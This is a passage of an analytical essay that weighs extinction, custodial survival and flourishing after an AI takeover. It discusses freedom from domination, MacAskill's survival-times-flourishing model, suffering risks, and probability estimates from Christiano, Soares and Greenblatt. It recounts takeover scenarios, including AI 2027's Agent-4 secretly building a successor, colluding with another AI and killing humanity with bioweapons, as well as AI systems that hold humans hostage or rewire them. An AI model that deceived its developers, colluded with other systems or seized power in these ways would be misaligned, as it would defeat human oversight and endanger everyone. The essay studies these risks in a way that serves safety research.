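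| Value of custodial survival | 0.9 | 0.000000001 |
| Value of extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from moving 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to custody | 0.09 | 0.0000000001 |
| Gain from moving 1 percentage point from custody to flourishing | 0.001 | About 0.01 |

The outcomes rank in the same order on both scales, but the priorities reverse. Suppose a government can fund only one of two projects. The first would make AI systems less likely to kill everyone if they took over, moving 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to custody. The second would help humans keep control, moving 1 percentage point from custody to flourishing. The first project is worth 90 times as much as the second for people now alive, but the second is worth about 100 million times as much as the first for the long future.

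The choice depends on c, the value of custody. The first project gains 0.1 × c and the second gains 0.01 × (1 − c), so they are equally good when c is 1/11, or about 0.09. If both projects moved the same number of points, the break-even value would be 0.5. Choosing between them only requires knowing whether c is above or below the break-even value, not whether it is 0.8 or 0.9.

Someone who takes both scales seriously could average them. The first project would then come out ahead if people now alive got just over 10 percent of the weight. This assumes that a full point is worth the same on each scale. If flourishing for the whole long future matters far more than flourishing for the present generation, the scale for people now alive would have to be shrunk before averaging, and 10 percent would be far too little. Moral philosophers disagree about how to compare stakes between theories, and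 about whether such comparisons are possible.

### Freedom from domination

Both scales count freedom only insofar as it improves the future in some other way. Rob Sparrow's objection to life as a pet comes from the republican tradition of political philosophy, which treats freedom differently. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, uses the slaves of Roman law as the clearest case of unfreedom. A slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because the master could always take it back. Pettit adds that in modern versions of this idea, any domination makes a person somewhat less free.

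In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow starts from Pettit's earlier definition of domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering agent to respect people's interests as they understand them. A government can therefore restrict citizens by law without dominating them, as long as they can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it.

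Sparrow uses this definition to answer three defences of a friendly superintelligence. The AI might interfere only for people's own good, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might ask people what they want and do it, but they would have no way to remove it if it stopped listening. Its designers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, but it would still be able to harm people if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

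He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans could not meet a superintelligence as equals, and Sparrow expects they would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also count against God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him, so a consistent follower of Sparrow should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks people should instead want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible without ruling out interference that would be right. In one example, humans corrupted by luxury decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might ever threaten them. An AI would stop them if it could overrule humans, but not if it could never act against their interests.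 Luck adds that parents can interfere in their children's choices and probably should be able to.

The alien example shows that domination can be worth accepting, but not that people should accept it permanently and in every part of life. Unlike children, who grow up and leave their parents' control, people in custody might never leave. Luck acknowledges that adults differ from children and is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

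Domination makes custody worse than flourishing, but it doesn't obviously make custody worse than extinction, since people wouldn't be free if they were dead either. Sparrow insists on seeing the prospect of humans becoming AI's pets as a threat and not a promise, but he allows that there could be circumstances in which they should agree to it. Avoiding extinction would be an obvious candidate. So a republican can rank custody above extinction and still place it far below flourishing. Pettit's theory doesn't settle how far below, because it doesn't set the value of freedom relative to a long and happy life. The political philosopher Niko Kolodny has questioned whether freedom from domination deserves such a central place in deciding what the law and the state should do.

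### If AI systems matter for their own sake

The one-billionth estimate assumes that whatever AI systems do with the rest of the universe has no value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it might be very valuable. The writer suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, in which case it could be hard to build an AI civilisation that isn't conscious. The writer also finds a person's wish for a luxury watch no worthier in itself than an AI's wish to make a paperclip, though the AI's goal might seem pointless to humans. Satisfying either wish could be good for whoever has it.

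*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes the low opinion of AI-run futures partly to the image of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The evidence, a poll on the writer's own Twitter account, is thin. The argument about wishes also treats AI wellbeing as a side effect of whatever the AI systems are trying to do, but a civilisation that set out to create good lives might produce vastly more value with the same resources.

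If the AI civilisation is worth 0.7 of flourishing, as *varieties of doom* suggests for a humanlike successor, then extinction at the hands of the same AI systems would be worth 0.7. Custody would be worth 0.7 plus one billionth, because the humans add their own small share. Moving 1 point from custody to flourishing would gain 0.003 instead of 0.01, while moving 10 points from extinction to custody would still gain only one ten-billionth. Valuing AI successors therefore makes both failures much less bad but leaves them almost equal.

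Some people who think about the long future pay little attention to whether humans survive a takeover. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that AI existential risk is almost entirely about the value of futures where "we" survive, even if all the humans die. Forethought points out that an AI civilisation would probably keep growing after a takeover. Anyone who calls the takeover bad for the long term therefore has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, because it isn't enough to believe that some civilisation is better than none.

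According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay that some AI systems might make good successors even without being aligned, but that building aligned ones would still be better. He also separated the question of whether an AI deserves moral concern from the question of whether humans should want it to inherit the future.

If AI systems matter morally, human control may also deserve a lower rank than the top place it usually gets. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Safety and Alignment*, discusses Klara, the safe, gentle and completely deferential robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. He thinks creating her would be an atrocity, because she would have a person's mind without the capacity to value herself as an equal. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers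 who create AI systems that merit moral concern will find it extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. A future in which humans decide everything and billions of AI systems like Klara do the work might not count as flourishing.

In a 2026 essay about handing control to AI systems that pursue the good, Forethought suggests a compromise in which present-day values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Humans would hold only a small share of the universe, as they do in permanent disempowerment, yet the outcome could do well on both scales. So a small human share is a disaster for the long future only if the rest of the universe is wasted.

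### Multiplying survival by flourishing

The best-known attempt to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the future is in MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*. The philosopher William MacAskill approximates the value of the long future as

value = S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of what might happen. F is an average over many futures, so it can be very low even when humans are in control.

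MacAskill's illustration sets the chance of survival (S) at 80 percent and the value of the future if we survive (F) at 10 percent of the best feasible future, which he says is close to his own view. Removing all risk of not surviving would gain 20 percent × 10 percent, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would gain 80 percent × 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would be as good as removing the risk. With other plausible inputs, the ratios in the supplement range from 1.9 to 9,801.

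These ratios measure the size of each problem, not how easy it is to solve. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his argument and claims only that work on flourishing is about as high a priority as work on survival.

The calculation favours flourishing whenever S is larger than F. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill noted that if F is 10 percent, this holds when existential risk is below 90 percent. One commenter doubted these assumptions, expecting humanity either to solve alignment and get a nearly optimal future or to fail and die. If S were 50 percent and F 90 percent, removing existential risk would be worth nine times as much as perfecting the futures in which humanity survives.

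Another adjustment favours MacAskill's view. A world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. In the supplement's example, a well-run world has F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. If we are equally likely to be in either world, F averages 10 percent. But 95 percent of preventable catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so F averages only 1.9 percent across the futures saved.

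A more basic problem is that the supplement treats a future as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Custody worth one billionth is well inside that limit, so billions of people could be alive and healthy in a future that counts as "not surviving". MacAskill says explicitly that disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence counts as not surviving, even without extinction. Moving 10 points from extinction to custody therefore changes neither S nor F, so the calculation can't be used to measure how much better custody is than extinction.

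A small difference in the value of custody can also change the ratio a lot. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 10 percent chance of custody and an 80 percent chance of human-run futures that average 10 percent of the best feasible value. If custody is worth 0.09 percent of the best feasible value, it counts as not surviving, S is 80 percent and the ratio is 36. If custody is worth 0.11 percent, it counts as surviving, S rises to 90 percent and the ratio rises to about 92. Preventing an AI takeover that leads to custody then counts as improving the future given survival, rather than as raising the chance of survival.

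*Better Futures* acknowledges this awkwardness in a footnote, which counts some AI takeovers as not surviving and others as lowering F. MacAskill considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found the boundary too blurry. He also thinks the value of the future after humans lose control is not close to zero, and that some people should work on increasing it.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post based on *Beyond Existential Risk*, suggested that most lock-ins that push civilisation off course would leave it with less than 10 percent of its potential, and so would be existential catastrophes. By that standard, much of what MacAskill calls a lack of flourishing would count as existential risk. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* points out that a 20 percent existential risk needn't mean an 80 percent chance that humans survive, since part of that risk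 may be that they survive without control.

### The objection that most people are already powerless

Most people alive today have no noticeable influence on where civilisation is heading, so some doubt that losing control to AI would change much for them. Human governments often pursue goals that few of their citizens share, and people disagree about which societies are good. A competent AI government that cared even slightly about humans might suit many people better. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, as saying that people want to be "the family pet". *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already dominates its users in the republican sense. If so, custody would take away a freedom that many people have already partly lost.

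One reply is that people hold control collectively. A voter almost never decides an election but still benefits from living in a country where voters can remove the government. Under custody, humanity would lose all of its influence, even though each person would lose only a tiny amount.

A second reply is that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. Someone living under a dictatorship today may have as little influence as someone in custody, but people have overthrown dictators before. Relying on AI for most work would not count as permanent disempowerment either, as long as people could still challenge its decisions and change how it is governed.

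The objection also compares custody with life as it is now, which won't last forever whatever happens. And the objection is much stronger if AI systems leave human culture alone than if they decide what people may become, since even office workers with no political influence can choose their friends.

For people now alive, though, the objection is partly right. Someone who has never had power may lose little in daily life when AI systems take it from those who did. Custody could also be better than the average human-run future. Suppose that half of those futures are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0.5 because a few people use AI to rule everyone else. Their average is 0.75, which is less than the 0.9 assumed for custody. For the long future, MacAskill's estimate means that an AI order would have to be worth more than 0.1, not 1, to improve on what humans would probably achieve. An order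 worth one billionth would be far below that threshold, but one run by AI systems whose own lives had enough value might exceed it.

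## When survival without control would be worse than extinction

The usual order reverses if the survivors' lives are so bad that, on reflection, they would prefer not to have them. That reflection must be informed by the relevant facts, including what has happened to the world and to their own minds.

People already make this judgment about individual lives. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were only imagining these conditions, so they may have judged them too harshly. People in Calcutta's slums, for instance, report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect. But Sotala and Gloor warn that someone can be satisfied with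 life and still have many bad feelings. They also point out that some people with terrible conditions choose euthanasia, which is harder to explain as a failure to imagine what the condition is like.

Judging a whole population's survival requires some way of combining its members' lives. The twelve-place list goes by whether most survivors would rather be alive. Sotala and Gloor's simplest calculation is similar, scoring a mostly happy life as +1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. Both methods ignore how bad the bad lives are. If 60 people have lives worth 1 and 40 have lives worth −5, most are glad to be alive but the total is −140.

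People's accounts of their own lives can't settle whether their survival is worse than extinction if an AI system can change what they want. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires them, without their informed consent, to have wildly different preferences. A population that sincerely adores its AI ruler because the ruler altered everyone's brain would therefore count as dead.

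Asking people to reflect helps only if the right people are asked. Rewired people will approve of their lives because the AI made them approve. Their earlier selves might reject a life they would have come to value, as the hospital patients may have done. The best judge is probably the earlier self with full knowledge of what the later life is like. But people born into an AI's care, with preferences the AI chose, have no earlier self to consult, so the main evidence is how their lives feel to them.

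Survival isn't necessarily worse than extinction if the survivors have been rewired but are happy. In Greenblatt's view, rewiring kills the original people and replaces them with contented strangers, which is about as bad for the original people as extinction. Some people would consider becoming such a stranger worse than dying, but survival is more clearly worse than extinction when it involves suffering.

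### What counts as a suffering risk

Researchers who study s-risks often use a broader definition than "worse than an empty future". Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. They count this as an s-risk, although only one being in ten billion is unhappy. If an AI tormented a few thousand people on a reserve, their suffering would not be astronomical in scale, but survival would be worse for them than extinction.

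Many s-risks don't depend on whether humans survive. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might build worker robots that feel pain, if pain is an efficient way to control them, or run conscious simulations of humans to study psychology and then delete them. It could do either after killing everyone. Such suffering could make a takeover worse than an empty universe, but it doesn't affect whether the same takeover would be better with or without human survivors. That comparison depends on suffering that occurs because the AI keeps humans alive.

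### How survivors could fall below the threshold

One possibility is that an AI system comes to value particular human responses. Greenblatt notes that humans feature heavily in training, so a misaligned AI might end up with preferences specifically about them. For example, if developers reward a system whenever people praise its answers, it might come to want the praise itself. Once in power, it could fill the world with beings that praise it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected that any human-related goals surviving a takeover would almost always lead to something like this, with crude simulated humans constantly saying "amazing work".

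An AI like that would care about what the beings say rather than how they feel. Other goals could require suffering directly. For example, a system trained to comfort distressed people might come to value comforting for its own sake, so it would always need someone in distress. Redwood Research's notes treat such goals as unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. Greenblatt thinks the resulting universes could be somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than ones optimised for suffering.

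An AI in conflict with an agent that cares about humans could also threaten to torture them unless it gets its way. Greenblatt adds that an AI might carry out such a threat on behalf of another system that pays it. In either case, the torture would probably be worse than death for the humans involved. Such threats work only against agents that care about the victims. Sotala and Gloor raise this problem for their own proposal to give AI systems a simple backup goal in case the main one fails. If the backup goal were to reduce suffering, rival superintelligences could coerce the AI by creating more suffering.

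The third route is a near miss, in which developers get an AI's goals almost right. Brian Tomasik discusses two examples on his website Reducing Suffering. In one, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. In the other, an AI has a perfect formula for human values, V, but a sign error makes it maximise −V. This is the error behind "hyper risk" on the twelve-place list.

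Tomasik hopes that the sign error is unrealistic, but people make similar mistakes. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call an email from hackers "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which gave the hackers access to the campaign chairman's account. A typo that turned the word into gibberish would have done no harm. An AI could also learn the wrong human values. Sotala and Gloor note that some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain.

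More alignment research could raise or lower the risk of a near miss. The risk is almost zero with no research, because the AI's goals would have little to do with humans, and zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so the effect of more research depends on which side of the peak we are on. Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. An AI that understood most human values might avoid torture, whereas an indifferent one would have no reason to leave it out of a useful simulation.

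In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes keeping AI designs far from any that could produce a "hyperexistential" outcome, meaning one worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He thinks adding a decoy to the AI's goals would fail, because the AI would see that the decoy was pointless and remove it from its successors. With such a decoy, developers would tell the AI that the worst possible event is somebody writing a particular meaningless number on a piece of paper, so that if its goals flipped, it would fill the universe with pieces of paper.

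He prefers that early AI systems never contain a complete description of human values. People who label outcomes for them could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If the AI's goal were then flipped, it would have no reason to prefer a fate worse than death to death itself. But, as a reader of Arbital noticed, such an AI would also have no preference between extinction and something worse, and it would not grant a dying patient's plea for death. If it were put in charge of human survivors, it couldn't tell whether their lives had become worse than death.

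### Nesov's argument from factory farming

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov gives a reason to expect that survivors would live well. He argues that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to run any process that hurts them as a side effect. Looking after humans properly would also take only a fraction of the resources allotted to them, so a superintelligence that kept them at all might as well do it properly.

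Sotala and Gloor describe a similar argument by a writer named West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People farm animals cruelly because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have likewise reduced the demand for forced labour. West grants that this doesn't rule out massive future suffering.

Nesov's argument needs several assumptions, most of which he states:

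- AI systems care about humanity at least slightly, much as people would not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out or suffer if sparing it were safe and almost free.
- They pass this attitude on to their successors indefinitely.
- Their advantage is overwhelming, so humans are neither useful nor dangerous to them.
- They have no other reason to do anything to humans.

The third assumption might not hold at first, while AI systems are gaining power but still need human workers or fear human resistance. Nesov himself places the remaining risk of catastrophe in this transitional period, which he thinks may last longer than people usually expect.

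The last assumption, which is mostly implicit, matters most. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are unintended consequences of pursuing large-scale goals, from agential ones, in which intelligent beings cause harm on purpose. Factory farming causes incidental harm, whereas the harm in Roman gladiator fights was deliberate, because the crowd came to watch people get hurt. A superintelligence with no use for human labour could still use humans as hostages, crave their praise or have a warped idea of their happiness. Nesov's argument makes exploitation unlikely but does not rule out any of these three possibilities.

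AI systems that care slightly about humans might also care in the wrong way. One commenter suggested that AI systems could preserve humans by spending about the same fraction of their resources on them as people spend on endangered species. Another agreed but replied that "we don't get to choose what existence means". Nesov answered that he was discussing what happens within the resources that AI systems have already set aside for humanity. That is a good answer if the AI systems care about human interests as humans understand them, but a much weaker one if they only want the species to exist.

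### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and an AI system called Agent-4 secretly builds a successor to serve its own interests. The successor strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two design a joint system, Consensus-1, which wins humanity's trust. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

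In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, laboratories and datacentres cover the Earth by 2035. Creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" sit all day in something like offices, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything. The AI engineered them because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, which came from a training process that rewarded research, coding and impressing automated evaluators. The creatures illustrate how an AI's goals can become fixed on a response it received in training.

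The creatures don't seem to fall below the threshold. They appear to be enjoying themselves, although the scenario describes only their behaviour, and an AI that wants approval needn't care whether they feel any joy. The test of informed reflection isn't much help, since creatures built to approve of everything would approve of their own lives too.

They don't look like human survivors either. Under Greenblatt's definition of extinction, human-like beings that an AI creates later don't count as survivors if they don't really descend from the humans now living. Nesov's idea of humanity's future is looser and could include minds that were never human, but only if humanity would endorse them on reflection as a good part of that future. It is hard to imagine people endorsing these beings. Someone who simply adds up happiness might rank this ending slightly above an empty planet, but humans would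 still be extinct, with a new species in their place.

The brain scans are the better candidates for survival. AI 2027 says in a note that, because of them, "arguably" only a few people died. Greenblatt would count the scanned people as dead unless, on reflection, they would accept being scanned and revived, including whatever happened to them afterwards. The ending is extinction with a chance of revival, which could be good or bad for the people revived. If Consensus-1 ran the scans as experiments, they could wake up to lives well below the threshold.

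The scenario presents AI indifference to humans as a possibility, not a prediction. According to the scenario's notes, it is also quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about human wellbeing to some extent.

### One ordering, different policies

Two people can agree that custodial survival is better than extinction and extinction is better than torment, yet disagree about what to do. As before, custodial survival is worth c and extinction 0. Survival below the threshold is worth −d. If p is the probability that survivors end up below the threshold, keeping humans alive after a takeover is better than extinction when

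(1 − p) × c > p × d

or, equivalently, when p is less than c / (c + d). With c at 0.9 and d at 1, survival is the better gamble unless p exceeds 47 percent. With d at 100, the limit is about 0.9 percent. Someone who puts p at one in a million can ignore torment in both cases. Someone who puts it at 2 percent can ignore it only in the first.

Estimates of p vary partly because people disagree about how many ways things could go wrong. Arbital describes torment as a much smaller target than extinction, since most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill everyone, and Nate Soares puts the chance of a dystopia close to zero. Althaus and Gloor reply that many unlikely routes can add up. Ten independent routes with a 1 percent chance each total nearly 10 percent. But if each has a chance of one in 100,000, the total is only about one in 10,000, so a long list of routes is weak evidence of a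 high total unless we know roughly how likely each one is.

People also disagree about d. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, a few of which win utopia while others bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than the number of units of happiness the buyer thinks make up for one unit of suffering. If the ratio is 100 to 1, someone who thinks ten units are enough should buy, and someone who demands a thousand should not. Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering, plausibly by a wide margin, but consider a ratio of a million to one far too optimistic.

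In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, Knutsson (2025) argues that it is especially wrong to risk somebody's extreme suffering without their consent to give somebody else a benefit that doesn't relieve anything bad. For example, getting an injured passenger to the hospital can justify speeding and slightly raising the risk to pedestrians, but making a passenger's pleasure more intense cannot. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that don't raise the risk of large-scale severe suffering. His argument applies most clearly to creating happy future generations, and less clearly to saving people who are already alive, which is closer to the drive to the hospital.

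In practice, the two camps can support many of the same measures. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of extinction or of suffering without increasing the other, such as preventing AI arms races. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, want responsible human control over AI, which people worried about extinction usually want too. But they warn against powerful AI that faithfully adopts today's values, because it could lock in society's neglect of suffering. Someone who expects good human values to prevent that suffering would see much less need for separate safeguards.

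Even a small chance of torment can weaken the case for racing to build superintelligence. In Bostrom's calculation for people now alive, up to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies was acceptable, because the worst outcome he counted was death. Adding a 5 percent chance of an outcome ten times as bad as a successful launch is good lowers the highest acceptable chance of extinction to about 42 percent. The forum post *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* proposes making this point to ageing leaders who might otherwise gamble on living forever.

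## Researchers' own probability breakdowns

How much these rankings matter in practice depends partly on how likely survival without control is. Most researchers who give a probability of AI disaster give a single number, but a few have divided theirs among several outcomes. Working out the chance of survival without control from such a breakdown takes at least two figures: t, the probability that AI systems take over, and e, the probability that everyone dies if they do. The chance is then

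t × (1 − e) + g

where g is the probability that humans lose control gradually, without anything the forecaster would call a takeover. If t is 40 percent, e is 25 percent and g is zero, survival without control has a 30 percent chance and extinction by takeover has a 10 percent chance. Hardly any forecaster supplies all three figures, and nearly all of them call their numbers rough guesses.

### Christiano's three answers

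People often asked Paul Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. In 2023 he gave a separate probability for each outcome they might mean, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lists these probabilities. In this table, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
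| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

Takeovers that kill most people account for 11 of the 22 percentage points Christiano gave to takeover, and most people live in the other 11. By "most" he meant more than half of all humans, so the takeovers that kill most people include some with billions of survivors. Survival without control only requires that some humans remain, so its probability is between 11 and 22 percent. One reader guessed that fewer than 70 percent of the futures in which most humans die end in extinction. If that also holds for takeovers, the probability of extinction by takeover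 is below 8 percent and the probability of survival without control is above 14 percent.

Another reader noticed that the 11 percent has a ten-year limit and the 22 percent doesn't. If there were a further 3 percent chance of a takeover that killed most people later, the deadly share would be 14 of the 22 percentage points, or 64 percent. Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. Some deaths could still fall outside the limit, since AI systems that took over in the ninth year could kill people in the twelfth.

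Christiano's figure for "doom" could be 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on the question. The 46 percent covers all ruined futures, and most people are alive in 26 of those 46 points, which makes survival more likely than not in a ruined future. But AI systems don't necessarily rule all of the futures in which people survive. Fifteen of the 26 points are for other mistakes, including dystopias run by humans, and would count as survival without control only if the mistake was to hand power to AI.

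These estimates assume that people try to prevent a takeover. If nobody did, Christiano would raise the probability that human-built AI takes over from 15 to about 50 percent. He told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33 percent one day and 66 the next. A commenter who put the total chance of takeover at about 30 percent thought that many people would live reasonable lives in roughly half of those cases, so the chance of everyone dying was 15 to 20 percent. That leaves 10 to 15 percent for survival without control, close to the bottom of Christiano's range.

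### Soares and Bensinger's value bins

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger instead sorted futures into seven bins by how much value the reachable universe ends up containing. Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, then gave odds for several scenarios. Two appear here as percentages, one in which humans build misaligned superintelligence and one in which they somehow never build superintelligence and no aliens disturb them.

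| Bin | What the future is like | Misaligned AI | Humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 percent of the potential value | Near 0 | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations | Near 0 | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | Near 0 | 3% |
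| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 10% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 90% | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | Near 0 | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Near 0 | Near 0 |

"Near 0" means above zero but below half a percent. Soares described all of these numbers as off-the-cuff.

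The bins aren't defined by whether humans survive. Suppose ten billion contented people live on a reserve on Earth, while machinery that feels nothing fills the other 4 billion galaxies. That future contains very little conscious experience for its size, so it belongs in Unconscious Meh. Even a thousand inhabited planets would hardly change the proportion. If the machinery covered Earth too and killed everyone, the future would still belong in that bin. The 90 percent therefore includes both extinction and most kinds of custodial survival, and the odds don't show how Soares would divide it between them.

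He does say elsewhere in the same essay that misaligned superintelligence would kill literally everyone. But in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he allowed that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer, or even around a star. He hadn't thought much about which was likely because he considered it unimportant compared with what happens to the rest of the universe, and his bins reflect the same priorities.

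The nine-to-one odds between the two "Meh" bins mostly reflect a guess about consciousness. *Losing the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that the chess computer Deep Blue played well without being conscious. It suggests that a superintelligence could run the universe without consciousness too, but stresses that this is only a guess. If the guess were wrong, a lot of probability would move to the higher-ranked Conscious Meh bin, but human survival would be no more likely.

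### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research give the most explicit estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill. If misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, and don't get it through honest trade with humans, Greenblatt guesses that humanity has about a 25 percent chance of extinction and that, on average, about 50 percent of the people alive at the time would die.

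AI systems that covered the planet in factories and power plants without regard for people would kill everyone, for instance by boiling the oceans. To avoid this, they could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, move everyone in, and then continue expanding. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Uploading people instead might use a trillionth. Even a very weak motive to keep humans alive could therefore be enough for people to survive, though it might not be enough to save the oceans.

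He puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85 percent. He also sees a 20 percent chance that a weak motive would fail to save people. The AI systems might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to them, or they might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause. They might also simply never get round to it, as human organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. So the chance that a weak motive exists and suffices is

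0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 percent. There is also perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, which would usually overcome these obstacles and cuts the failure rate from 20 to about 15 percent. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly at all. After these adjustments, Greenblatt ends up with a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

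AI systems might want to kill humans or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because of an odd preference left over from training. Greenblatt estimates an 8 percent chance that this causes many deaths and a 4 percent chance that it causes extinction.

AI systems might kill people during a takeover, either to win power or to keep it, and failed attempts by other AI systems could kill many more. Weaker systems would have more reason to kill, since they couldn't be sure of winning otherwise, although they might also want human allies for a while. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. One reader thought this was far too low because an AI could start a nuclear war. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people and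 that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, an average of about 35 percent of people die, which adds roughly 25 points and brings expected deaths to 50 percent of people. Humanity therefore has a 75 percent chance of surviving a takeover, while the average person alive today has a 50 percent chance.

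The 75 percent figure depends on two of Greenblatt's definitions, one that lowers it and one that raises it. He counts forcibly rewired people as dead, so a planet full of them could be an extinction, and someone who counted only living bodies would put survival higher. But he also calls an outcome extinction only if everyone is dead within 300 years of the takeover, so a human reserve that died out after 500 years would count as survival. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers it unlikely that humans would last long after gradually losing control, even if developers had solved alignment. Anyone who thinks the same about takeovers could accept Greenblatt's 75 percent and still expect extinction in nearly all of those cases after the 300-year cutoff.

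Greenblatt's estimates have changed. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. He later changed the chance of more than 99 percent dying to about 20 percent. That is lower than the 25 percent his notes give for extinction, even though extinction is the rarer event. The definitions also changed. In the comment, people didn't count as killed if AI systems let everyone die of old age and then ended civilisation. In the notes, this would normally count as extinction if the takeover caused it. Differences of 5 or 10 points between these estimates probably don't mean much.

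### Would AI systems spare anyone?

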